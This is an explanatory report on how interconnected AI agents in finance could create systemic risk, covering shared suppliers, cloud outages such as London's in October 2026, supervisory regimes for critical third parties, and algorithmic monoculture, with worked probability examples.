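# Systemic risk from interconnected AI agents that act for people in finance, regulation and business

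## What it means for AI agents to act for people, and when their failures become systemic

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as trading, paying or filing, without approval for each step. People and firms have begun to use agents to move money, buy goods, answer customers and prepare official reports. Most harm from a faulty agent stays small, such as one person paying a wrong bill or one firm filing a wrong form. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of a system disrupts the whole and harms people who did nothing to cause it. Agents can add to that risk when many of them depend on the same inputs or react to one another, because a single fault or piece of news can then trigger thousands of actions together. Economists and regulators studied this pattern in banking long before AI agents existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

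### A savings agent, step by step

Delegation means giving an agent authority to act in the name of a person or firm. Suppose a saver keeps £10,000 at a bank and asks an agent to earn the best safe return on it. The saver delegates by giving the agent permission at the bank to move at most £10,000 a day, and only to accounts on an approved list.

Each morning the agent collects interest rates and financial news from a data feed. It passes them to a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which many products and agents run. The model generates a proposed action, such as moving the whole sum to another bank. Ordinary software checks the proposal against the saver's limits. If it is within them, the agent sends an instruction, the bank moves the money, and the saver gets a notification at lunchtime.

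The saver approved a goal and two limits, perhaps weeks earlier, but nobody approved that transfer. The limits will stop a transfer that is too large or goes to a stranger, but they cannot stop a foolish one that stays within them, such as moving money out of a sound bank because of a false story. The agent also needs a feed, a model, a cloud computer to run on and a working connection to the bank. Each of these becomes a shared dependency (an input that many agents need at the same time) once other people's agents use it too.

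A fixed algorithm for the same job might follow one rule, such as moving the money whenever another bank pays 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points) more. Anyone can read that rule and work out what the algorithm will do tomorrow. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) describe how language models differ in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. A traditional algorithm gives the same answer every time, they note, while a system built on a language model can answer the same question differently on different days. It can also take in words, pictures and sound, and make discretionary decisions with little or no supervision. The savings agent can therefore respond to a newspaper story that no programmer foresaw, which makes it useful but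 also means that nobody can list its responses beforehand. The difference is not absolute, though, because fixed algorithms also act before anyone can check them. High-speed trading by such algorithms set off flash crashes, sudden plunges in price that soon reverse, well before language models arrived.

A chatbot that only advises leaves the saver to make the transfer, and the saver may check the story first, put it off or forget. This stops some errors and spreads the rest over days. But it stops fewer than one might hope. Cecchetti and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed advice they knew came from an AI, even when it conflicted with other information they had and with their own interests. When users follow a chatbot's advice this way, it has practically the same effect as an agent, only more slowly.

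Regulators have had some trouble deciding what to compare an agent with. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes agents as systems that plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently. An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps, too many for staff to follow in real time, according to TechInformed's account of the consultation (2026). In its June draft, the board suggested that firms adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". It dropped the phrase from the final guidance in October and warned instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, as The Express Tribune reported in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*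 (2026). The board also asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The savings agent shows why the phrase was a poor fit. Told to find the "best safe return", it may well stay within its limits and still shift the entire sum every morning for a hundredth of a percent, which a human assistant would know not to do.

### Who pays when an agent fails

Suppose a false story about a sound bank enters the feed. The agent moves £10,000 elsewhere, and the saver loses a few pounds of interest. If 200,000 savers use agents with the same feed and the same model, £2 billion leaves the bank within hours. The bank has lent most of that money out. To pay the savers, it sells assets at whatever price it can get and stops lending to some borrowers. Its sales lower the value of similar assets at other banks. Each saver has still lost only a few pounds, and the company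 that sells the agent has lost some customers. Economists call the rest of the damage an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision that caused it.

The externality also affects how much care the company takes. Let *c* be its spending on safeguards, *p(c)* the chance of such a failure, which falls as *c* rises, and *L* the total loss to everybody. If the company bears only a share *s* of the loss, it is in the company's interest to minimise *c + p(c)·s·L*, but in society's interest to minimise *c + p(c)·L*. If *s* is 5%, even a company that is neither reckless nor badly informed will stop spending when another £1 of safeguards would reduce its own expected loss by £1, although that £1 would reduce the total expected loss by £20.

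Finance had a problem with excessive risk taking before AI agents, and Cecchetti and colleagues trace it to two old features of the system. Public safety nets, such as deposit insurance and emergency lending by central banks, make depositors indifferent to what their bank does with their money, and limited liability means that owners can't lose more than they invested. AI agents enter a system that already has both features, and the firms that develop the underlying models are mostly beyond the reach of financial supervisors.

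*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) extends the pattern beyond finance to electricity grids and social welfare. It includes slow damage as well as sudden collapse, such as the polarisation that it attributes partly to recommendation algorithms on social media. Its central point is that a system can behave badly even when every component behaves well, so someone has to assess the whole system separately. The paper draws on scenarios and a survey of earlier literature. It describes a possible blackout in which a mistake in an AI-driven grid brings a society to a halt, but gives no case in which this has happened.

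### Five sources of systemic risk

Cecchetti and colleagues sort the sources of systemic financial risk into five categories, all of them older than AI.

Liquidity mismatch arises when an institution owes money at short notice but has tied up its own money for years. For example, a bank that funds thirty-year mortgages with deposits can be solvent and still unable to pay if every depositor asks for cash on the same day.

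Common exposure means that many institutions face the same risk. A wave of mortgage defaults hurts every lender with a large mortgage book, including lenders that have never dealt with one another. Interconnectedness means that losses can pass from one institution to another through their dealings. If a builder cannot repay bank A, and bank A therefore cannot repay bank B, then bank B loses money because of a builder it has never dealt with.

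Lack of substitutability arises when a critical service has very few suppliers. Card payments run largely over the Visa and Mastercard networks, and a shop that loses both cannot quickly switch to another. Cecchetti and colleagues also cite the faulty CrowdStrike software update that disabled millions of Windows computers in July 2024 (they misdate it to July 2025).

Leverage is the use of borrowed money to invest. An investor who buys £100 of shares with £90 of debt loses half of their own £10 when the price falls by 5%. The lender asks for repayment, the investor sells, the price falls again, and other investors in the same position have to sell as well. The same loop runs upwards in a boom, when rising prices make borrowing easier, so economists call the effect procyclical.

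Cecchetti and colleagues ask which of eleven existing features of AI could create or worsen each of these sources of risk. They judge that the difficulty of monitoring AI systems could contribute to all five, and that the concentration of suppliers and the uniformity of models could each contribute to four. Nearly every feature could worsen liquidity mismatches and common exposures. The exercise helps show where to look, but it rests on the judgement of four economists and records only whether a link exists. They acknowledge that a feature with two links could be more dangerous than one with four.

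### Four kinds of event that look alike

Discussions of AI and financial stability often run together four kinds of event. The savings agents can serve to separate them.

In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because something they all rely on has failed. For example, if the cloud service that the agents run on goes down, no money moves and bills go unpaid, even though the agents have made no decision.

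Correlated decisions are decisions by separate agents that are more alike than chance would explain. Suppose that over a year, agents consult the same model at different times and repeatedly mark down the same small bank. No single day looks unusual, but the bank eventually can no longer attract deposits, and its managers may never learn why.

Synchronised action is many agents acting in the same direction at the same time, whether or not their assessments agree. For example, agents built by different companies on different models might all withdraw money from their owners' savings on the last day of January because tax bills are due. The bank would have to meet all those withdrawals at once, even if the agents' assessments of it differed completely.

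A cascade is a sequence in which one failure or action triggers the next. For example, an agent with a very large account withdraws its money, the bank's share price slips, a second agent treats the lower price as bad news and withdraws too, and the price slips further. This can happen even if the agents share no supplier, model or timetable, as long as one reacts to the effects of the other's actions.

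The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A backup cloud service deals with the outage but not the rush at the tax deadline. Using a greater variety of models should make decisions less alike, but agents with different models may still react to the same falling price. Real incidents will often combine several kinds of failure. In the false story example, a corrupted feed led agents to make similar decisions, the decisions took effect in the same hour, and the bank's forced sales then passed the damage on to other banks. An investigator who knew only that £2 billion had left the bank could not tell which of these contributed most to the damage. In a simulation, the investigator could find out by rerunning the morning without the shared feed, with the agents staggered, or with each agent's effects hidden from the rest, but no one can rerun the morning at a real bank.

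### The argument in four premises

The case for special concern about agents comes down to this:

1. Many agents rely on few shared inputs.
2. They act before a person can check what they are doing.
3. One agent's action changes what other agents see or do.
4. Those who deploy the agents do not carry the full cost of failure.

The conclusion is that system-wide losses can grow even while each agent becomes more reliable.

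Suppose 1,000 agents each fail on one day in a hundred. On average, ten fail per day, whether or not their failures are linked. If they fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day, and the chance of more than thirty failing on the same day is below one in a million. If they fail only when a shared input fails, none fail on ninety-nine days in a hundred, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day.

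The average number of failures is a poor guide to damage when damage grows faster than the number of failures, as it does when each forced sale lowers the price for the next seller. If damage grows with the square of the number of agents failing together, expected damage per day is about 110 units for the independent agents and 10,000 for the agents with a shared input. If the shared input then improves, so that it fails on one day in two hundred, and its better record attracts ten times as many users, each agent fails half as often but expected damage per day rises from 10,000 units to 500,000.

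In this example, greater reliability would have halved the damage if the number of users had stayed fixed. The damage increases because people delegate more, and growth in use of about 41% would be enough to cancel the improvement. The conclusion therefore depends on people responding to reliable agents by delegating more. Cecchetti and colleagues think this is likely. They expect that where AI outperforms humans in good times, people will trust it more and take more risks, including in tasks where nobody has tested the system. The conclusion also depends on damage growing faster than the number of failures, and how much faster it grows is an empirical question.

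In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the British financial system as a whole, examined what might happen when several agents respond to similar information or interact across firms. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank warned that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify market swings and pressure on liquidity as their use expands.

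Every step of this argument can be disputed. Firms add their own data and limits to the models they buy, so agents built on the same model won't necessarily make the same decisions. Few firms let an agent do anything important yet without a person's approval. Agents that process information better than people may steady a market by buying what frightened people sell. Liability, capital rules and the loss of customers already make firms that deploy agents pay for much of the harm. Herding also predates AI agents, since risk managers have long learned the same theory from the same textbooks and bought their software from the same few vendors.

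Cecchetti and colleagues reply that the claim that agents would make markets steadier assumes perfect markets, which do not exist. That seems too quick, because better-informed traders could dampen a price swing even in a quite imperfect market. Whether agents will do so depends on how they trade and how much money they control. The objection about human approval is easier to test, because regulators have asked firms what they allow their agents to do.

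### How far adoption has gone

The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers and markets. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents.

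| What firms reported | Share | Firms asked |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI | 86% | 196 |
| Agents of any kind in use | 80% | 105 |
| Agents that support human decisions | 80% | 105 |
| Agents that carry out actions within preset rules | 46% | 105 |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% | 105 |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% | 105 |
| Agents for trades, payments or approving customer outcomes, in use or planned within a year | at most 9% | 105 |

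The share of British financial firms using AI is a poor measure of the risk at issue here. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put it at 75%, compared with 58% in the 2022 survey, though the regulators caution that the mix of respondents has changed. The 80% of firms with agents is also a poor measure, because it includes "agents" that draft recommendations for a human to accept or reject. On the definition used above, these are closer to chatbots that advise. The relevant rows are those in which the software acts, where the share falls from 46% to 2% (about two of the 105 firms) as the agent's freedom increases.

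The exposure extends beyond those two firms. An agent working within preset rules may carry out thousands of actions that nobody looks at, and the savings agent, with its daily limit and approved list, could plausibly go in the row for preset rules or the row for broad autonomy. The rows can't be added up because one firm can run several kinds of agent and appear in more than one row. Because the survey counts firms, a large bank and a small broker have equal weight in these percentages, however much money passes through their systems.

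Top financial firms generally seem cautious about using AI for trading. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story of 13 November. The article also notes that the British sample is small and that the firms reported on themselves.

Evidence from outside Britain is less precise. The FSB's consultation says that adoption of AI in general, rather than agents specifically, appears to have accelerated since 2024, with internationally active banks, large trading firms and asset managers, and payment providers relatively far ahead. Banks use AI freely in fraud detection and document handling but are still more careful about using it for core financial decisions.

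The figure for agents that often appears beside the FSB's work, 52% of industry respondents in a global survey, comes from a different source, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). TechInformed describes these firms as "actively adopting" agentic AI, while Retail Banker International describes them as "experimenting" with it. "Experimenting" fits the breakdown better, since 29% of respondents were running pilots and 23% had gone further. These figures don't measure how many of the agents could act without approval, so the 52% is not comparable with the British 2%.

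None of these figures covers agents that customers choose for themselves. The British regulators asked financial firms about the systems those firms use, so the answers would not include a saver who gives a technology company's agent access to a bank account. The bank might see only an ordinary customer who moves money rather often.

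## Shared suppliers and failures that hit many users at once

When a customer connects an agent to a bank account, the bank has no contract with the companies that keep the agent running. The bank often can't name those companies, and the customer usually can't either. But a power cut at one of them can stop every agent that relies on it. Banks and shops shared suppliers long before they had agents, so there are past failures to learn from.

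### What an agent needs to keep running

The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the supply chain behind generative AI into five layers: specialised chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained foundation models, and applications. The infrastructure is mostly cloud computing, which firms rent over the internet. The FSB judges chips to be the most concentrated layer, and a few global companies also dominate the cloud.

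An agent needs some of these layers only once. If a chip factory closes, AI companies will have trouble expanding next year, but the savings agent will still move money tomorrow morning. Other services have to work at the moment the agent acts. These include the feed, the model, the connector (software that lets one company's system send instructions to another's), and the clouds that run the agent and the model, which may be the same. The bank may rent cloud computers too. So the most concentrated layer isn't necessarily the one most likely to stop agents on a given day.

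Suppliers have suppliers of their own. Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026) describes an outage at the company, which rents out computers for AI work. On 10 March 2026, its power provider's planned maintenance went beyond what the provider had announced, and several racks of machines lost power. More unannounced interruptions followed over the next few hours. A firm running an agent on those machines might not have known about the power provider, even if it had vetted Nebius thoroughly.

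In June 2025 Google sent a faulty update to its cloud systems worldwide, and they began rejecting requests from outside, according to Computing's *Google Cloud outage takes Cloudflare with it*. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, relied on Google for some of its own services, and those failed as well. Users also reported trouble at Shopify, the credit-reference company Equifax and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Cloudflare said that "we are ultimately responsible for our chosen dependencies". A shop that used the affected Cloudflare services also depended on Google, probably without knowing it.

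### Downtime in a chain and downtime in common

Suppose an agent needs five services in a row, each of which works 99.9% of the time, and their failures are unrelated. The agent works only when all five do:

0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

It is therefore down about 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, although no single service is down for more than nine hours.

If all five services sit in one building and only ever fail together, the agent loses just under nine hours a year instead of 44. Each user therefore has a sound reason to buy everything from one supplier. But all the other users have the same reason, and if they all choose the same supplier, they all lose service at the same time.

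Suppose 100 firms are each down 1% of the time. As with the 1,000 agents earlier, sharing a supplier doesn't change the average number of firms that are down, but it makes them more likely to be down at the same time. The chance that ten or more are down at once is about 8 in 100 million if they fail independently, and 1% if one shared supplier causes all the downtime. Most real cases lie between these extremes.

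| Cause of each firm's 1% downtime | Firms down on average | Time with ten or more down | Time with all 100 down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own faults | 1 | about 2 seconds a year | practically none |
| One-tenth a shared supplier, the rest own faults | 1 | nearly 9 hours a year | nearly 9 hours a year |
| A shared supplier only | 1 | 88 hours a year | 88 hours a year |

In the middle row, shared faults cause only a tenth of each firm's downtime, but they still put all the firms out of service at once for nearly nine hours. Those hours would remain even if the firms eliminated every fault of their own.

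Sharing a supplier also makes a backup less useful. A firm whose system is down 1% of the time might add a second with the same record. If the two fail independently, both are down for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each system's downtime comes from a cloud they both use, both are down for about nine and a half hours. If the shared cloud causes all the downtime, the backup prevents none of it. Two agents from different companies can look like a main system and a backup, but if both use the same foundation model, an outage of that model stops both.

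Whether two systems count as separate depends on the fault. A second site in another country protects against a broken cable, but it would have done little in June 2025, when Google sent a faulty update to all its regions.

### The London outage of October 2026

At 06:53 on 20 October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the main power to a building in Google Cloud's London region. Google Cloud's incident report (2026) explains why the building's backups failed to take over.

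The building normally draws power from two separate feeds, A and B. Diesel generators back them up, and batteries cover the five minutes or so that the generators need to start. Six days earlier, a routine generator test had revealed problems, and engineers had disconnected feed B for repairs. When feed A failed, a controller should have started the generators. But its voltage sensors were on the outer side of the open switch, where feed B was still live, so it detected normal voltage and didn't start them. The backup controller also failed to start them because it ran the same program and used the same sensors.

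Staff tried to switch the supply remotely, but the controller blocked that too. By the time they moved the building to a standby connection, the batteries had run out. The machines lost power at about 07:00, and the supply began to return at 07:54. Recovery took much longer than the power cut because engineers had to check storage devices that had stopped without shutting down properly. Google puts the whole disruption at 6 hours and 8 minutes.

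The London region has three zones, so that customers can carry on in two if one fails. The other two kept power, but customers' systems automatically moved their work there within minutes, and the sudden load exhausted the spare capacity. Requests queued or failed. Some databases began switching over up to 95 minutes late because the notifications meant to trigger the switch were delayed. Some control services in the healthy zones also depended on components in the failed one. A common-cause failure in one building became a cascade across the region, partly because customers' systems switched zones automatically to avoid the failure.

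Lloyds, Halifax, HSBC and Revolut reported disruption, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google Cloud outage hits U.K. banks* (2026). The outage affected card payments and cash withdrawals at Revolut, a digital bank, according to KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks, public sector websites*. Revolut said that customers' money and data were safe. In *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, a blog post, the technology adviser Neely (2026) reports that Revolut's service was still partly degraded at 5pm, about four hours after Google says the disruption ended. ING's German bank also had trouble with its app that day, but said it saw no sign of a link to an outside supplier.

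These were failures of ordinary banking services, and there is no sign that they set off forced sales or a run on any bank. In a speech about a week later, the FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, the chair of the Single Resolution Board, the EU authority that deals with failing banks, described how an outage could lead to something worse. If a technical failure made a bank's records unreliable while depositors were withdrawing money, the authorities couldn't tell whether the bank was failing. Its position might get worse while they waited for good data, but acting without it might mean closing a bank that could have survived.

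Any agent running only in that building would also have stopped. The harm from a stopped agent depends on its job. If the savings agent misses a day at a bank that pays 25 basis points more, its owner loses about seven pence. If an agent that has to repay a company's loan by noon stops at eleven, the company can default. An agent may also stop after withdrawing money from one account but before paying it into another. When service returns, thousands of agents may repeat their unfinished requests at once, and the surge can cause a second outage. Google's engineers let traffic back into the London zone gradually so that the backlog could clear.

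Some evidence suggests dependence on a single AI company. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, which compared ChatGPT outages with financial market activity. The outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors already used ChatGPT for its outages to show up in market data. But these investors were mostly asking ChatGPT for help rather than having it act for them, and an association doesn't establish how much of the change the outages caused.

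### Whether a few large suppliers are safer

A bank that leaves a large cloud company has to run its systems somewhere else, and its own data center may well be worse. The FSB accepts that well-resourced suppliers can improve a firm's security and resilience. It also points out that few financial firms could afford to build a foundation model, so many of them must either buy one or do without.

Moving to a large shared supplier can increase total damage even if the supplier is more reliable than the firms were on their own. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that there are 100 firms and damage grows with the square of the number down together. If the firms run their own systems and each is independently down 1% of the time, expected damage at any moment is about 2 units. If they all move to one supplier that is down a fraction *p* of the time, expected damage is 10,000*p*. The two are equal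 when *p* is about 0.02%, or an hour and three-quarters a year, so the move reduces total damage only if the supplier is more than about 50 times as reliable as each firm was. If damage grows only in proportion to the number of firms down, any improvement in reliability reduces it.

The disagreement is largely about whether damage grows faster than the number of users affected. It could, because customers of one failed bank can pay with another bank's card, but not if all the banks fail at once. On the other hand, a supplier with 100 important customers in trouble will put everything it has into the repair, and creditors tend to be more forgiving of late payment when everyone is late. Nobody has measured which of these effects are stronger for AI agents.

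Large suppliers do have long outages. Google Cloud (2026) traced an outage of nearly 15 hours in the Netherlands in July 2026 to a three-millisecond voltage drop that led to a cooling failure. For a customer that relied only on the affected site, either this outage or the London one would use up several years of the allowance in the example. A customer with working copies in several regions would have lost much less, so it is hard to judge the risk from a supplier's size without knowing how its customers have arranged their systems.

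### The FSB chair's warning

Unlike a cable break, an attack can be timed, and attackers can use one flaw against 100 firms and their backups on the same day. On 31 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about this sort of risk. His most immediate concern was the effect of the most capable AI models on cyberattacks, according to the FSB's press release (2026). In its summary of the letter, the FSB (2026) wrote that the models could change the speed, scale and economics of attacks enough to undermine confidence across whole markets.

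Bailey warned that firms with shared dependencies could be disrupted simultaneously, and told firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for more vulnerabilities and faster software patching, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026). Faster patching carries its own risk, because an update that every firm installs within hours is itself a shared dependency, as the CrowdStrike failure showed. Firms can reduce the risk of all installing the same faulty update by trying it on a few machines first, but this leaves known vulnerabilities open for longer on the rest.

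The letter warned about what attackers might do and did not report an attack that had stopped many banks at once. Agents inside banks matter here mainly because they increase the number of important tasks that depend on the same suppliers. Bailey asked financial firms for strong recovery plans as well as prevention, and for resilience at their shared suppliers.

### How supervisors can measure dependence

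A supervisor can't inspect every supplier, so it has to decide which ones matter. The FSB recommends using four criteria for this, which it had already developed for outside suppliers in general.

| Criterion | What the supervisor needs to find out | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Whether losing the service would seriously impair a firm's viability, critical operations or legal duties | Number of critical applications that use outside AI |
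| Concentration | How far firms rely on one supplier or a small group | Number of critical AI services that depend on one supplier or closely connected suppliers |
| Substitutability | Whether firms could replace the service, and how quickly | Cost of switching and time needed |
| Systemic relevance | Whether a failure would affect many institutions or the wider system | Share of the sector's assets held by firms whose critical operations use outside AI |

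High concentration alone need not be dangerous. Every bank in a country might use the same AI tool to summarise meetings, and if it failed, staff would take notes by hand for a day. A fraud-detection model used by only three large banks to approve card payments would be a greater worry if they had no replacement.

The best figures on concentration come from the Bank of England's 2024 survey, which the FSB summarises. Outside suppliers implemented 33% of AI uses in British finance, up from 17% in 2022. The three largest cloud companies accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use. The top three model suppliers made up 44% of those that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. But firms rated only about 16% of the uses that outside suppliers implemented as highly material. On these figures, British finance in 2024 relied on a small group of suppliers mostly for work it could have managed without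 for a while. The survey predates most of the agents now in use, so this may no longer hold.

The indicators also have practical weaknesses. Supervisors usually rely on firms to judge which services are critical. Counting suppliers at only one layer can also mislead. If two model developers each serve half the banks, the market for models looks reasonably diverse, but every bank depends on the same cloud provider if both developers rent from it. The FSB's count of "closely connected" suppliers is meant to catch such cases, but it depends on firms knowing who their suppliers' suppliers are.

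Substitutability has had the least attention. The FSB surveyed its member authorities in early 2025 and received 28 responses. It found little evidence that any authority was studying in depth whether firms could replace their AI services. This is a serious gap, because firms that cannot switch during an outage must wait for the supplier to recover. How quickly they need a replacement depends on the task. Three weeks may be acceptable for a quarterly report, but not for card payments.

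Governments have similar trouble with their own suppliers. After a global Microsoft outage in November 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, complained that the government had been unable to tell the committee how much it spent on IT or with whom (UK Parliament, *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages*, 2026). A government would struggle to work out which suppliers it could replace without a list of them.

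### Fallbacks, second suppliers and manual work

Monzo, a British digital bank, keeps a small backup platform for emergencies. Its main platform runs around 3,000 services. The backup, Monzo Stand-in, has 18 systems, which run on Google's cloud and use entirely different code, according to FStech's *Monzo customers hit by multi-hour outage*. During an outage, customers can use it to pay by card, receive transfers, withdraw cash and freeze a lost card. The different code matters as much as the separate systems, because a copy of the main program would probably contain the same faults, which was the weakness of Google's two controllers in London.

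An even simpler fallback for an agent is a fixed rule, which is much less capable than the agent but doesn't need a foundation model to run. If the savings agent loses its model, the rule can leave the money where it is and alert the owner. For an agent that makes urgent payments, the rule might pay bills already on an approved list and hold the rest.

A fallback also needs testing under the conditions it will have to work in. Regular tests of the London generators missed the wiring error, which came to light only when the supply failed with one feed disconnected. Google has since tested the generators by cutting the live supply and making them take the full load.

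A second supplier means more work as well as another subscription. Different models can respond differently to the same instructions, so a firm has to test its agent on both and keep both versions up to date. The FSB warns that too many suppliers can leave a firm with systems too complex to manage well, and that companies selling cloud services and models together may make it expensive to leave. It says open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could ease some of these problems. A firm can keep one on its own machines, and small models need far less computing power. The backup model may be weaker than the main one, but it only has to do the essential work for a few hours.

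The externality described earlier also applies to backups. A firm bears only part of the losses its outages cause, so it may decide against buying a backup that would be worth the price to society as a whole.

Many firms may also need the same spare capacity at once. A firm moving alone can safely assume that another cloud has room for it, but a hundred firms moving together can't, as the overload in London's two healthy zones showed. Reserving capacity in advance solves this, but someone has to pay for the idle computers all year.

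A firm can fall back on manual work instead of a second supplier if it still has enough people who know how to do it. If an agent handles 6,000 invoices a day and a clerk can handle 80, replacing the agent for a day takes 75 clerks. A firm that has kept five clerks can process only 400 invoices, so it needs to decide beforehand which ones cannot wait. The clerks also need to practice more than once a year to stay familiar with work the agent normally does.

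People also need enough time to act. In London, they restored the power by hand, but this took roughly an hour and the batteries lasted about five minutes. Google has now written manual steps for staff to complete before the batteries run out, and staff practise them twice per shift.

### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

Until recently, British financial regulators could oversee a cloud company only through the banks that used it. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that growing reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight (HM Treasury, 2024). In 2023 Parliament passed a law allowing direct oversight of critical third parties (CTPs), outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The rules took effect in January 2025. The first suppliers came under oversight on 13 July 2026, according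 to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026).

The Treasury designated British or European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. They must manage risks to the critical services they provide and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They must also follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*. The oversight covers only the resilience of services to British financial firms, and banks remain responsible for choosing suppliers and planning for what happens if one fails.

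The EU has a similar arrangement under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). In 2025, EU regulators designated 19 technology companies, including Google Cloud, as critical to the bloc's finance industry, KSL reports. The British regulators have signed an agreement to share information with their EU counterparts, which should save the suppliers some duplicate work.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the four British designations. Google and Microsoft sell access to foundation models, but the Treasury designated them as suppliers of cloud and other technology services. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had recommended designating AI companies as well as cloud companies, according to Simmonds (2026). More designations may follow, since Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) describes the first four as part of a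 rolling programme. However, the British process took five years from the committee's finding to the first designation, while firms can adopt a new model in weeks.

The London outage came 14 weeks after Google's designation. The regulators can't fairly be blamed for missing a badly placed voltage sensor in one building, since Google's own engineers also missed it and documents and interviews rarely reveal such faults. Oversight also has costs, which suppliers can pass on to customers, and it could backfire if firms treat designation as an endorsement and all turn to the same four companies. The FCA stresses that designation is not authorisation.

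Regulators can make sure that the lessons of one supplier's outage reach its competitors. Google is checking its own sites for the same controller fault, but it has no authority over Amazon's or Microsoft's. A bank can test whether its systems move successfully to another zone, but it can't test what happens when every other bank moves there in the same minute. Regulators who oversee both the banks and the cloud companies can add up the capacity that all the banks' emergency plans would need at once and compare it with what the suppliers have spare.

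## Similar models that make similar decisions

An outage stops every agent that depends on the failed supplier, but agents can also act alike when everything is working. Suppose two savers use agents from different companies, and the agents run on different foundation models in different clouds. Both agents read that the finance director of a small bank has resigned, judge the bank to be riskier, and move their owners' money out. Neither agent has malfunctioned, so a backup supplier would not have prevented the withdrawals.

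### Why agents from different companies agree

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models pick up the same associations, such as what tends to happen to a bank after its finance director leaves. The developers then use similar methods to steer the models towards answers that people prefer. Many of the deployed agents also read the same news.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) offer two possible explanations for the similarity. More capable models may detect the same patterns in overlapping data, or training on human preferences may push models from different companies towards the same responses. They did not test which explanation is right. They also cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who compared more than 350 language models and found that models agreed on roughly 60% of incorrect answers.

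Agents can also act alike because their owners are in the same position. In a market that Ross and colleagues simulated, all the traders started with the same holdings, so they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time, whichever model they used.

However, the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, points out that two systems may reach different conclusions from the same public information because their architectures differ.

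Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for reliance on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin the whole harvest if every field has the same crop.

### The same applicant refused everywhere

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared hiring algorithm can leave everyone worse off even if it is more accurate than what each firm would use alone. Suppose two employers hire from the same pool and use the same ranking, which mistakenly puts an excellent candidate near the bottom. Both employers miss that candidate. If the second employer made its own ranking, that ranking might be less accurate on average, but it would give the employer another chance to find the candidate. Each employer still has a reason to choose the more accurate shared ranking for itself.

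*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) looks at the effect on applicants. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five reject about 32 of every 100,000 suitable applicants. If they use the same model and the same information, all five reject the same 20,000. Each employer has the same error rate in both cases, so an audit of one employer would not reveal the difference. The example is hypothetical, and real employers fall somewhere in between because they look for different things and ask for different information. The same calculation applies to borrowers who try several lenders.

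How serious this is depends partly on whose losses count. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a mathematical limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when employers follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets of the kind it models. But overall welfare can stay almost the same while thousands of suitable people find no work, because other people fill the jobs. Rejected applicants would usually try elsewhere, but that doesn't help them when other employers follow the same advice.

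### How many independent decisions a million agents make

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a study of AI agents that manage people's investments, gives a formula for the number of independent decision-makers that a large population of agents amounts to:

effective number = 1 / [(1 − *h*)*C*], where *C* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*H*

*H* is provider concentration, the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares. It is also the chance that two agents picked at random use the same provider. *r* is the share of a model's view that is common to all providers' models. *h* is the share of each agent's view that comes from personal context, such as the client's age, debts and plans.

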